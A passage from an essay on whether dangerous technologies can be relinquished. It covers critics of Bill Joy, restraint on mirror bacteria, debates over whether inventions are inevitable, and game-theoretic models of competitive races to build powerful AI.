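The philosopher Max More had already replied to Joy in May on behalf of the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. He therefore considered voluntary worldwide relinquishment a utopian fantasy, and thought that enforcing it would create a "frightening dystopia". He thought relinquishment by only some countries would be worse than none, because it would disarm the responsible ones. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on protection against their misuse.

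More's argument omits many options between unanimous consent and tyranny. Only the people able to build a technology have to refrain, and for most advanced technologies they are a tiny fraction of humanity. Governments can influence many of them through research grants, export controls and inspections, which are somewhat coercive but hardly dystopian. More's point about disarmament is stronger, at least for technologies that protect whoever has them. It doesn't apply to a technology that endangers its owner as much as anyone else, which is roughly why the United States decided it would be safer without biological weapons.

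More also disagreed with Joy about values. Ageing and disease kill people every day, and he considered each year of delay in curing them a moral harm. He did not think that improving humanity's chances of survival would be enough to make relinquishment the right choice. Other critics, including the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, doubted that anyone could identify the dangerous technologies in advance. In Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars were a good thing.

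### When a ban drives research underground

A ban does two things to the work that continues in spite of it. It reduces the amount of work, because most scientists obey the law and the rest have to hide. It may also make each remaining project more dangerous, because nobody is supervising it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a ban stops 95 percent of the research in some field and makes each surviving project ten times as dangerous. The total danger falls by half, since 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the ban stops only 80 percent, the total danger doubles. Writing *s* for the share of the work that survives and *m* for the factor by which secrecy multiplies the danger of each project, a ban reduces the danger when

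s × m < 1

Kurzweil's argument depends on this product being greater than one. He wrote that development would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but hiding impedes development too, because a secret team can't publish, advertise for staff or ask another laboratory why an experiment failed. This matters most for work that needs many specialists, unusual supplies and years of trial and error. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Two years later it killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent that chemists had understood for decades.

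Governments have the resources to work in secret. The Manhattan Project was secret and very fast, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after it signed the 1972 treaty against them. The treaty failed to stop that programme but did not drive it underground, because the programme was already secret. Evidence about covert research is thin, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *s* or *m* for any technology.

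Kurzweil's argument is strongest if Joy was right that knowledge alone will be enough to build these weapons, because someone who needs only published instructions and a spare room can easily hide. In that case, a ban has to come before the instructions exist, while the work is still slow and expensive and depends on the open exchange of results.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to stop a technology at that early stage. Many molecules in living things, like hands, have left and right forms that mirror each other but do not match. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Mirror life would be organisms with all of this reversed. They can't evolve from existing life, because every molecule would have to flip at once. But chemists can now make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers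 are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two skills could eventually build a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explained that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might hardly respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on those alone. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including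 humans.

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group warning against mirror life included scientists who had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. People rarely campaign against their own research without good reason, so this makes the warning more credible, though not certain. Asimov Press also points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the group's technical report, and that nobody knows how infectious or deadly a mirror organism would be. The most direct way to find out would be to make one, which the scientists want to prevent.

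Their proposal is a detailed example of fine-grained relinquishment:

- Authorities should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should announce that they will not pay for it.
- Nobody should produce a complete mirror genome, or a full enough set of mirror proteins to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical units of mirror DNA and RNA.
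- Research on individual mirror molecules for use as drugs should continue without new restrictions, and so should most work on synthetic cells.

The scientists want anyone who tries to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. They want to keep *s* small by making the work hard to do in secret.

Adamala and colleagues are stricter than Kurzweil was. His guideline would allow a replicator that cannot survive in nature, and More had commended Drexler's idea of machines that stop working without some rare ingredient. Biologists can do something similar by engineering a bacterium to depend on a molecule not found outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues reject even a mirror bacterium with this safeguard. It could escape its dependence through evolution or human error, and once it existed, another biologist could easily remove the safeguard. So giving up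 a dangerous design also means giving up any safe design that could easily be turned into it.

Scientific and international bodies have mostly supported the warning. The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts, and the government published the notes, which are not a statement of policy, as *Mirror life* (2025). According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people could misuse. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe, and urged people to use the decade or more before anyone could build such an organism. The UN Secretary-General's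 Scientific Advisory Board went a little further in *Mirror Life* (March 2026), calling for clear "red lines" and suggesting a dedicated global forum to define them.

Governments have been slow to act on these recommendations. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* in July 2026 that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, want the United States to seek an agreement with China first, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the rivalry it was meant to avoid. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the researchers expect that some people may still try to create mirror life, either because they do not believe the warnings or because they think they could control a mirror organism as a weapon.

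Support for this restraint has been easy to win partly because nobody makes money from mirror bacteria, and giving them up would not take a product from any company or a treatment from any patient. The main suggested use is as living factories for mirror-molecule drugs, and chemists can make those molecules by other means. Competition gives firms little reason to take the next step toward making the bacteria, so the condition Kurzweil's argument depends on is largely missing. For the same reason, mirror life is weak evidence about whether people could give up a technology that already earns billions. Its absence today also doesn't prove that the warning worked, since nobody could have built it by 2026 anyway.

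Companies could still develop a commercial interest in one component, the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a working mirror version might produce mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can. Building one would also be a large step toward a mirror cell. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build one, but the 2024 proposal does not specifically call for a ban on mirror ribosomes. If a company finds a profitable use for them before governments decide whether to allow them, a later ban would take away something people depend on.

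## Whether inventions come when their time is ripe

The biologists who decided against building mirror cells can prevent mirror life only if nobody else builds it. Kurzweil's argument holds as long as some firm takes the next step, no matter which. Both cases depend on how easily one inventor can replace another. If several people are always close to making the same invention, one person's refusal will hardly delay it.

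In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case that inventors are replaceable. They write that people will invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" and by much the same methods, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not keep it from the valley floor. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, because engineers who think automation is coming anyway will have fewer qualms about working on it. This interest is a good reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

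### The case for a fixed order

Inventions have prerequisites. People could not build telescopes before they could grind lenses, or install electric lights before they could generate electricity. Players of strategy games call a chart of such dependencies a tech tree, and Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover this tree rather than design it.

They support this with cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently invent or discover the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out the process smelters still use to extract aluminium, dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone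 at the US Patent Office on February 14, 1876.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that developed without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, a concept of zero, stone monuments, monarchs and tax officials. They infer from this that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

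Only comparisons between societies that did not exchange ideas, such as the Aztecs and Spain, can show whether a whole society might have gone another way. The aluminium case cannot show this, because Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and both worked just as better generators were making electricity cheap enough for large-scale smelting. Their coincidence shows that the process could have been invented without Hall, but not without nineteenth-century industrial science. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) explains that the concept of multiple discovery is meant to convey how much scientists owe to exchange within a community.

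### Lists of multiple discoveries

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. It has 148 entries, including calculus and the theory of natural selection, which they collected from histories of science and technology. They thought that once a society had boats and steam engines, someone was bound to build a steamboat.

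The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, after studying 264 cases with Elinor Barber. He held that multiple discovery was "the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed special explanation. He argued that many of those only appear to be isolated. Henry Cavendish and Carl Friedrich Gauss, for example, left important results unpublished, and the people who rediscovered them looked like sole discoverers until someone read the two men's papers. Other scientists abandon their work when someone else publishes the result first, so nobody learns that they were close.

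In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology. He drew on surveys of hundreds of significant inventions and on histories of the most famous ones, and concluded that in almost every case two or more teams had come up with the invention at about the same time. The exceptions were often accidents, such as penicillin.

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists prove multiple discovery happens but can't show how common it is, because nobody compiled them from a full count of discoveries. Famous inventions also produce lawsuits and quarrels over priority, which leave records for historians. Some of the listed discoveries may not have been independent. Historians still argue about whether Bell learned of part of Gray's design through the patent office. Merton's hidden multiples are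 real, but if every sole discovery may have had an unknown rival who gave up, no historical record could count against his view.

### A thousand apples

Even if Merton's count is sound, it would not follow that discoveries are inevitable, as a simple model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price shows. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined a tree with 1,000 apples, each a possible discovery, and 1,000 people who each reach for one apple at random without looking at what the others are doing.

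If *m* is the average number of people reaching for each apple, the share of apples that exactly *k* people reach for is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of independent chance events. Here *m* is 1, so nobody reaches for a fraction e^(−1) of the apples, or about 37 percent. Out of 1,000 apples, nobody reaches for about 368, exactly one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264.

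Multiple discovery would seem normal to the people under this tree, because 632 of them would choose the same apple as someone else and only 368 would have one to themselves. Yet together they would miss more than a third of the apples. A high rate of multiple discovery is therefore weak evidence about the discoveries that nobody made.

With 2,000 people reaching, about 135 apples remain. It would take about 6,900 people to bring the expected number down to one. In this model, what a society finds depends heavily on how much effort it puts into looking, even though every apple was within reach from the start.

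The psychologist Dean Simonton tested curves of this kind on real lists in 1979, including one of 579 multiples that he had compiled himself. An average of about 0.8 attempts per discovery fits that list well:

| People who made the discovery | Price's model (m = 1) | Merton's list | Curve for Simonton's list (m = 0.8) | Simonton's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown | About 1,360 | Unknown |
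| One | 368 | Not counted | About 1,090 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 | 435 | 449 |
| Three | 61 | 51 | 116 | 104 |
| Four | 15 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 | 4 | 8 |

Cases with two discoverers are by far the most common in both lists, which counts against a strong view of inevitability. If ten people worked on every problem and each had an even chance of solving it, five would typically succeed, and double discoveries would be rarer than quintuple ones. The lists look more like what would happen if many people worked on each problem and each had a small chance of solving it. On Simonton's curve, discoveries made once also outnumber multiples by nearly two to one, contrary to what Merton believed.

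The figures for discoveries that nobody made are much less secure, because they can't be observed and come only from extending the curve. Other models could fit the same lists. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that Simonton's approach neglected communication. News of a discovery stops other people working on it, so double discoveries might dominate even if a dozen people were close. In that case, fewer discoveries would be missed than the curve implies.

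Price's model also treats every apple as equally attractive, and Merton's list has far more discoveries with five or more finders than the model predicts. If half the apples instead attracted 1.8 people each on average and the other half only 0.2, the number of multiples would barely change, from 264 to about 277. But the number of missed apples would rise from 368 to about 492, because more people would crowd around the obvious ones.

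But an apple missed the first time can still be picked later. If another 1,000 people arrive who can see which apples have gone, and each reaches for one of the 368 left, only about 24 remain. Price's model is therefore evidence against discovery on schedule, but it fits well with eventual discovery, provided that people keep looking and share what they find.

### How often ordinary discoveries coincide

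Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit nearly every finished structure in a shared database, usually before they publish, so duplicated work is visible even when another team publishes first. Clancy reports that the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found independent discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar risk, about 2.5 percent for each project. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications, although that figure misses overlaps that never led to a formal dispute.

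In Price's model, a rate of 2.9 percent corresponds to only about 0.06 attempts per possible discovery, which would leave about 94 percent of possible discoveries unmade. Taken literally, this means hardly anyone is working on most possible discoveries at a given moment, though they may still be made later.

To estimate how long it might take someone else to make a missed discovery, Clancy assumes that the yearly chance *p* of this happening stays constant. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in *n* years is then (1 − p)^n. Over twenty years, that chance is 54 to 67 percent if *p* is 2 to 3 percent, and 12 percent if *p* is 10 percent. In reality, *p* may change over time, since new tools can make an old problem easy, or a field can go out of fashion.

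Important discoveries are probably made independently by several teams more often than minor ones. Hill and Stein found that proteins likely to bring their discoverers many citations attracted far more teams, and papers on proteins that several teams solved gained 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that the main lines of human knowledge would have developed anyway, but the details could have been different. He thinks the discoveries that might have been missed are those whose importance nobody could foresee, because few people were looking for them.

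This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument, since AI is obviously important and thousands of people are working on it. One engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize probably won't prevent anything. But this reasoning applies only to people who act alone. If half of Price's apple pickers go home, more fruit is left unpicked, and a government can remove many inventors at once by cutting research funding.

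Scientists have twice lost touch with each other on a large scale. During the First World War, enemy countries' journals arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 percent. Clancy describes how Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their topics grew less similar every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had hardly studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

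Soviet and American mathematicians came to work on somewhat different things, which suggests that prerequisites alone do not decide what people discover. But the differences were not very large. Clancy notes that American mathematics did not obviously improve in quality after the Soviet results arrived, which may mean that the most important ideas had already spread between the two countries or that each side had found them on its own.

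### Societies that went different ways

Luke Drago also has an interest in this dispute, as co-founder of the company Workshop Labs and an advocate of AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. The explanation may still be partly right, because many Inca roads climbed mountains by steps, where carts were useless. Either way, two large empires did without a technology that Europeans considered basic.

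The Aztec and Inca empires both had to keep track of people and goods, but they did so in different ways. According to Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a history textbook, the Aztecs made books of pictorial signs on paper or deerskin, while officials in the Andes kept population and economic records on khipus, assemblies of coloured and knotted strings. Someone could have correctly predicted that a state as large as the Inca empire would keep records, but would have been wrong to expect writing.

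The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected many such divergences. In *No True Scotland*, he mentions Cahokia, a powerful, hierarchical North American society without writing, and the stick charts Pacific islanders used to learn navigation. He also includes forms of government, such as the Khitan practice of running two administrations side by side. Elsewhere in his series, he argues that such differences were not all frivolous, obvious dead ends, or simply results of local materials and needs.

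Maas also points out that many arguments for convergence are circular. If "civilization" means a society with cities, monuments and bureaucrats, then all civilizations have them by definition. Surviving remains also make the ancient world look more uniform than it was, because stone buildings last longer than wooden ones. The Kushan empire, for example, built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Pakistan, but lightning burned them down.

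The economist Robert Heilbroner reasonably objected to such cases because he thought technology follows a more predictable path under capitalism, where an "economic force field" guides it, than it did in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that old societies innovated more than people assume, and that historians don't agree on which earlier technologies made the Industrial Revolution possible. This answers the charge that premodern cases are irrelevant, but it doesn't show that modern competition leaves societies as much room to choose as the Incas had. If Inca carts are too remote from modern markets to count, then so are Aztec street grids, which are Barnett and colleagues' best evidence about whole societies.

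### Inventions that came late

Even if inventions had to come in a fixed order, their dates could still vary. The Roots of Progress, in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, calls inventions such as the cotton gin and the bicycle "ideas behind their time" because they seem to have come much later than they could have. *Romae Industriae* similarly argues that ancient Rome had the materials and the uses for several technologies but lacked the ideas and a culture that encouraged them. Drago adds that Greeks built a geared device to track the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again for more than a thousand years.

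Claims that an invention came late are hard to prove. A bicycle needs light, strong wheels, decent roads and buyers with some money, so someone who says it came two centuries late has to show that all of these were available two centuries earlier. The opposite claim, that inventions come when their time is ripe, has a worse problem, because it predicts nothing unless its supporters list the prerequisites in advance. Otherwise they could explain any late invention by a missing prerequisite.

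Barnett and colleagues measure the gap in one case. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. A gap of about two years is very short, but computing power was available on that scale only because people had spent heavily on it, and it was not the only prerequisite. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the neural network design that such models use, and that OpenAI's first donors expected no return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can verify that, but it is easy to believe that general AI would be at least a few years further away without them.

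Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of making their theory impossible to refute. They limit their strongest claim to technologies that offer overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute, and he suspects they would say that any technology that failed to arrive was not useful enough. The charge is fair unless they say beforehand which technologies qualify. They do name one, AI that can replace human workers entirely, so events could prove them wrong about it.

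### How much convergence can support

Inventions come in a rough order because some are prerequisites for others. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a chart of more than 1,550 historical technologies and the links between them, in which no technology can depend on its own descendants. But such a chart fixes the order only within each line of descent. Two separate lines of five inventions each can be interleaved in 252 ways without putting any invention before its prerequisites, and in two of these one whole line comes before the other. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. Barnett and colleagues' argument also requires a fixed order across lines, which their examples don't show.

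The view that inventions are eventually discovered also has decent support, at least for ideas that many people can recognize as important. Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that major technological paradigms would probably eventually appear if history ran again, because nature's regularities are the same for everyone and inventors can search for what is useful. He also expects people to strongly influence the timing, order and details.

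Even if a discovery will come "sooner or later," it can take a very long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas could rightly count this as a multiple discovery, but biologists did without the idea for 34 years even though it was in print.

Whether separate inventors arrive at the same design depends on how many designs work. There were very few cheap ways to extract aluminium, so Hall and Héroult found the same one. There are many ways to record a number, and people in the Andes and Mexico chose different ones. Barnett and colleagues point to the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately and both work like a camera. The two eyes are wired differently, however, and only the human one has a blind spot. A camera-like eye may be close to inevitable even if the blind spot is not.

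Inventing something does not ensure that it will be widely used. Craftsmen were making revolvers in the 1500s, about three centuries before Samuel Colt made them a common weapon, and the Aztecs used wheels only on toys. Nobody could have predicted either outcome by counting simultaneous inventors, because use depends on costs, customers and rivals.

Even someone who thinks a technology is inevitable can care about when and how it arrives. In *Water Above the Ocean*, the blogger Keller calls himself a technodeterminist and agrees that water runs downhill, but notes that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. He thinks America, Canada and India would all have become independent from Britain eventually, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and millions of people displaced. In his view, people who speed up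 automation give society less time to prepare, and they are responsible for that even if automation was coming anyway.

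## Whether competition takes the choice away

A country may decline to build or use a technology even if anyone could invent it. Kurzweil's economic imperative is the argument that such a country would lose to those that accept the technology. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that this pressure is real but specific to one period of history. He accepted that inventions come in a rough order, but pointed out that many societies never pursued production technology very hard. Hero of Alexandria's steam engine, for example, remained an expensive toy.

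In Heilbroner's account, this changed in the West after about 1700. Markets began to reward anyone who could produce more cheaply, and new machines spread from firm to firm because they were profitable, without anyone deciding that society should have them. Governments could have softened the effects, but the prevailing belief was that they should leave markets alone. From the middle of the nineteenth century, organized science steadily added new possibilities. To the people living through this, machines seemed to arrive by themselves, "in a manner as indifferent as it is imperious".

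Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular age, in which people have released the forces of technical change but their means of guiding those forces are "still rudimentary". That age includes socialist countries if they aim to produce as much as possible as cheaply as possible. Heilbroner's position is more hopeful than Kurzweil's, because he thought enough public control over technology would end the problem even if economic competition continued. He didn't describe what that control would look like.

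One of his examples shows how much institutions matter. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not become established in either country, because governments took little interest and there was little profit in it. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds to block it. French gunsmiths had used the method for muskets, and France and Britain were at war for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. If military rivalry always forced states to adopt useful technologies, France and Britain should have adopted this one first.

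### Dafoe's theory of selection

Dafoe tried to explain why competition nevertheless seems to override people's choices over long periods. His thesis, military-economic adaptationism, describes a process much like natural selection. Groups differ in how they live and which technologies they use, and some of these differences make a group richer or stronger in war. Because groups compete for land, customers and capital, one group's gain puts pressure on the rest, which either copy the successful group or lose resources to it. Over time the survivors grow alike in the traits that help them win wars and markets, though they may still differ in everything else.

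In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Dafoe recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology opens a door but does not make anyone walk through it. He replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". He now works for Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI, but he began developing the theory as a doctoral student, years before he joined.

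Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. They kept most foreigners out and, according to Dafoe, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Historians dispute how far this went, since Japan never gave up guns completely. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Being an island that was hard to invade helped Japan keep its choice for more than two centuries, but the choice lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone.

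Dafoe's other case is Britain's electricity supply. The historian Thomas Hughes described how Britain kept small local power plants, which suited its preference for local government, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament created a board in 1926 to build the national grid. The First World War had shown how wasteful the old system was, but Britain replaced it in peacetime, so cost probably mattered more than any immediate threat.

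For selection to work in this way, several conditions have to hold:

- the groups are in contact and can take resources from one another;
- the technology adds to wealth or military strength, and not just to comfort or prestige;
- the advantage matters before the group without it can catch up;
- no higher authority stops the competition or changes its rules.

Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although he notes that politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that a rival is getting ahead.

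Wars are rare, so most of this pressure comes from governments anticipating defeat, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the aircraft. This explains why governments buy weapons in peacetime, but it also makes the theory hard to test. An outside observer can't tell whether a government buys a weapon because it would otherwise lose a war or because its generals like it. Governments can also be wrong about which technologies they need.

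Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of the theory on two centuries of data. They found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, which they attribute to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. This is decent evidence that rivalry affects the speed of adoption, though the evidence about cause is weaker because there is only one international system and much else changed along with the distribution of power. A faster average also doesn't show that any country had to adopt any particular technology.

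### How large the advantage has to be

Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One of them gives up a technology, and its growth rate falls below its rival's by *d* each year. After *t* years, its size relative to the rival is

relative size = e^(−d × t)

which reaches one half when t = ln 2 / d, or about 0.69 / d.

| Growth lost each year | Time until the country is half its rival's size |
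|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | About 690 years |
| 2 percentage points | About 35 years |
| 10 percentage points | About 7 years |

No government plans 690 years ahead. Thirty-five years is about a generation, which is long enough to notice the problem and change course. Seven years is less than two terms of an American president. So anyone who claims that competition leaves no choice has to estimate how large the penalty is, and for a technology nobody has built yet, that estimate is mostly guesswork.

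A country can also fall behind a rival without getting poorer. If the rival grows at 3 percent a year and the abstaining country at 1 percent, then after 35 years the abstaining country's economy is about 40 percent larger than when it started, while the rival's is nearly three times as large. That may satisfy the abstaining country's citizens but probably not its generals, because military strength depends on the relative size of the two economies. If the abstaining country's economy started out four times as large as the rival's, the rival would take about 70 years to catch up at these growth rates.

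The calculation assumes that the penalty recurs every year. If a technology instead raises output once, by 10 percent, and growth then returns to its old rate, a country without it stays about 9 percent behind. Many individual products probably work like this. A technology that speeds up research could raise the growth rate for much longer, which is one reason people expect AI to be different.

A country that abstains from a technology can also adopt it later. Japan did, and about fifty years after Perry's arrival it defeated Russia in a war. If late adopters can catch up, abstaining puts them at a disadvantage only until they do. Competition takes away the most choice when the leader can make its lead permanent.

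### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

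A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose that every team has chosen safety *s*, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and it is now slightly more likely to turn that victory into a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

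s × e / µ = 1 / n

s = µ / (e × n)

If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e), and falls as the importance of skill (µ) increases.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so the weakest teams cut the most corners. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team matters. Writing Δ for that advantage, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to the same limit, because with any more caution the second team would find it worth competing. When µ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

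| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and only 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

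The model describes how careful teams will be once they are racing. It can't show that they have to race, because it assumes that no team can stay out and that somebody always wins. It also assumes that the first team takes the whole prize. If several teams could share the market, as the makers of most products do, they would have less reason to take risks.

Even within the model, the teams would do better if they agreed to take full precautions. With two teams, full enmity, µ = 1 and no information, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5, but a team that did so alone would usually lose and could expect only 0.125. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this outcome by building trust, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims.

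### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival does better by building the technology, whatever the other does. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's, using illustrative numbers.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

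If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

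| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to hold back as long as B does, and builds only if it fears B will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A holds back if *p* is above two-thirds. In this game a believable promise, or inspectors both sides trust, may be enough to stop both sides from building. A promise isn't enough in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by breaking it.

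The two games differ in whether a country would rather build the technology alone or have nobody build it. That depends on how dangerous the technology is to its owner. Suppose that building it alone brings a prize worth *V*, but with probability *r* it causes a disaster that costs the builder *D*, and that shared restraint is worth zero. Building alone is then attractive only if

r < V / (V + D)

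If the disaster would be ten times as bad as the prize is good, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. Rivals may also disagree about *r*. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent would want to build even if its rival held back, while one that puts it at 20 percent would hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. Evidence of danger that both sides accept could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Biologists are trying to do roughly this with mirror life, where the prize is also small.

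Repeated rounds also help countries keep an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1 at once, but if its rival then builds in every later round, it loses 2 each time. A country does at least as well by keeping the agreement if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and it fails in a race with a permanent winner because there are no later rounds.

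The race model resembles both games. Suppose the two teams in the last example could choose only between full precautions and a safety level of 0.5. Against a fully careful rival, a team could expect a payoff of 0.5 by staying careful and about 0.44 by choosing the lower safety level, so it would stay careful, as in a stag hunt. But real teams can also reduce their precautions slightly. Against the same rival, a safety level of about 0.82 brings an expected payoff of 0.54. The rival then goes a little lower, and the two keep undercutting each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. If real races work in a similar way, small violations are the main concern, and a rule would need a clear standard that inspectors can check.

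### Bostrom's completion conjecture

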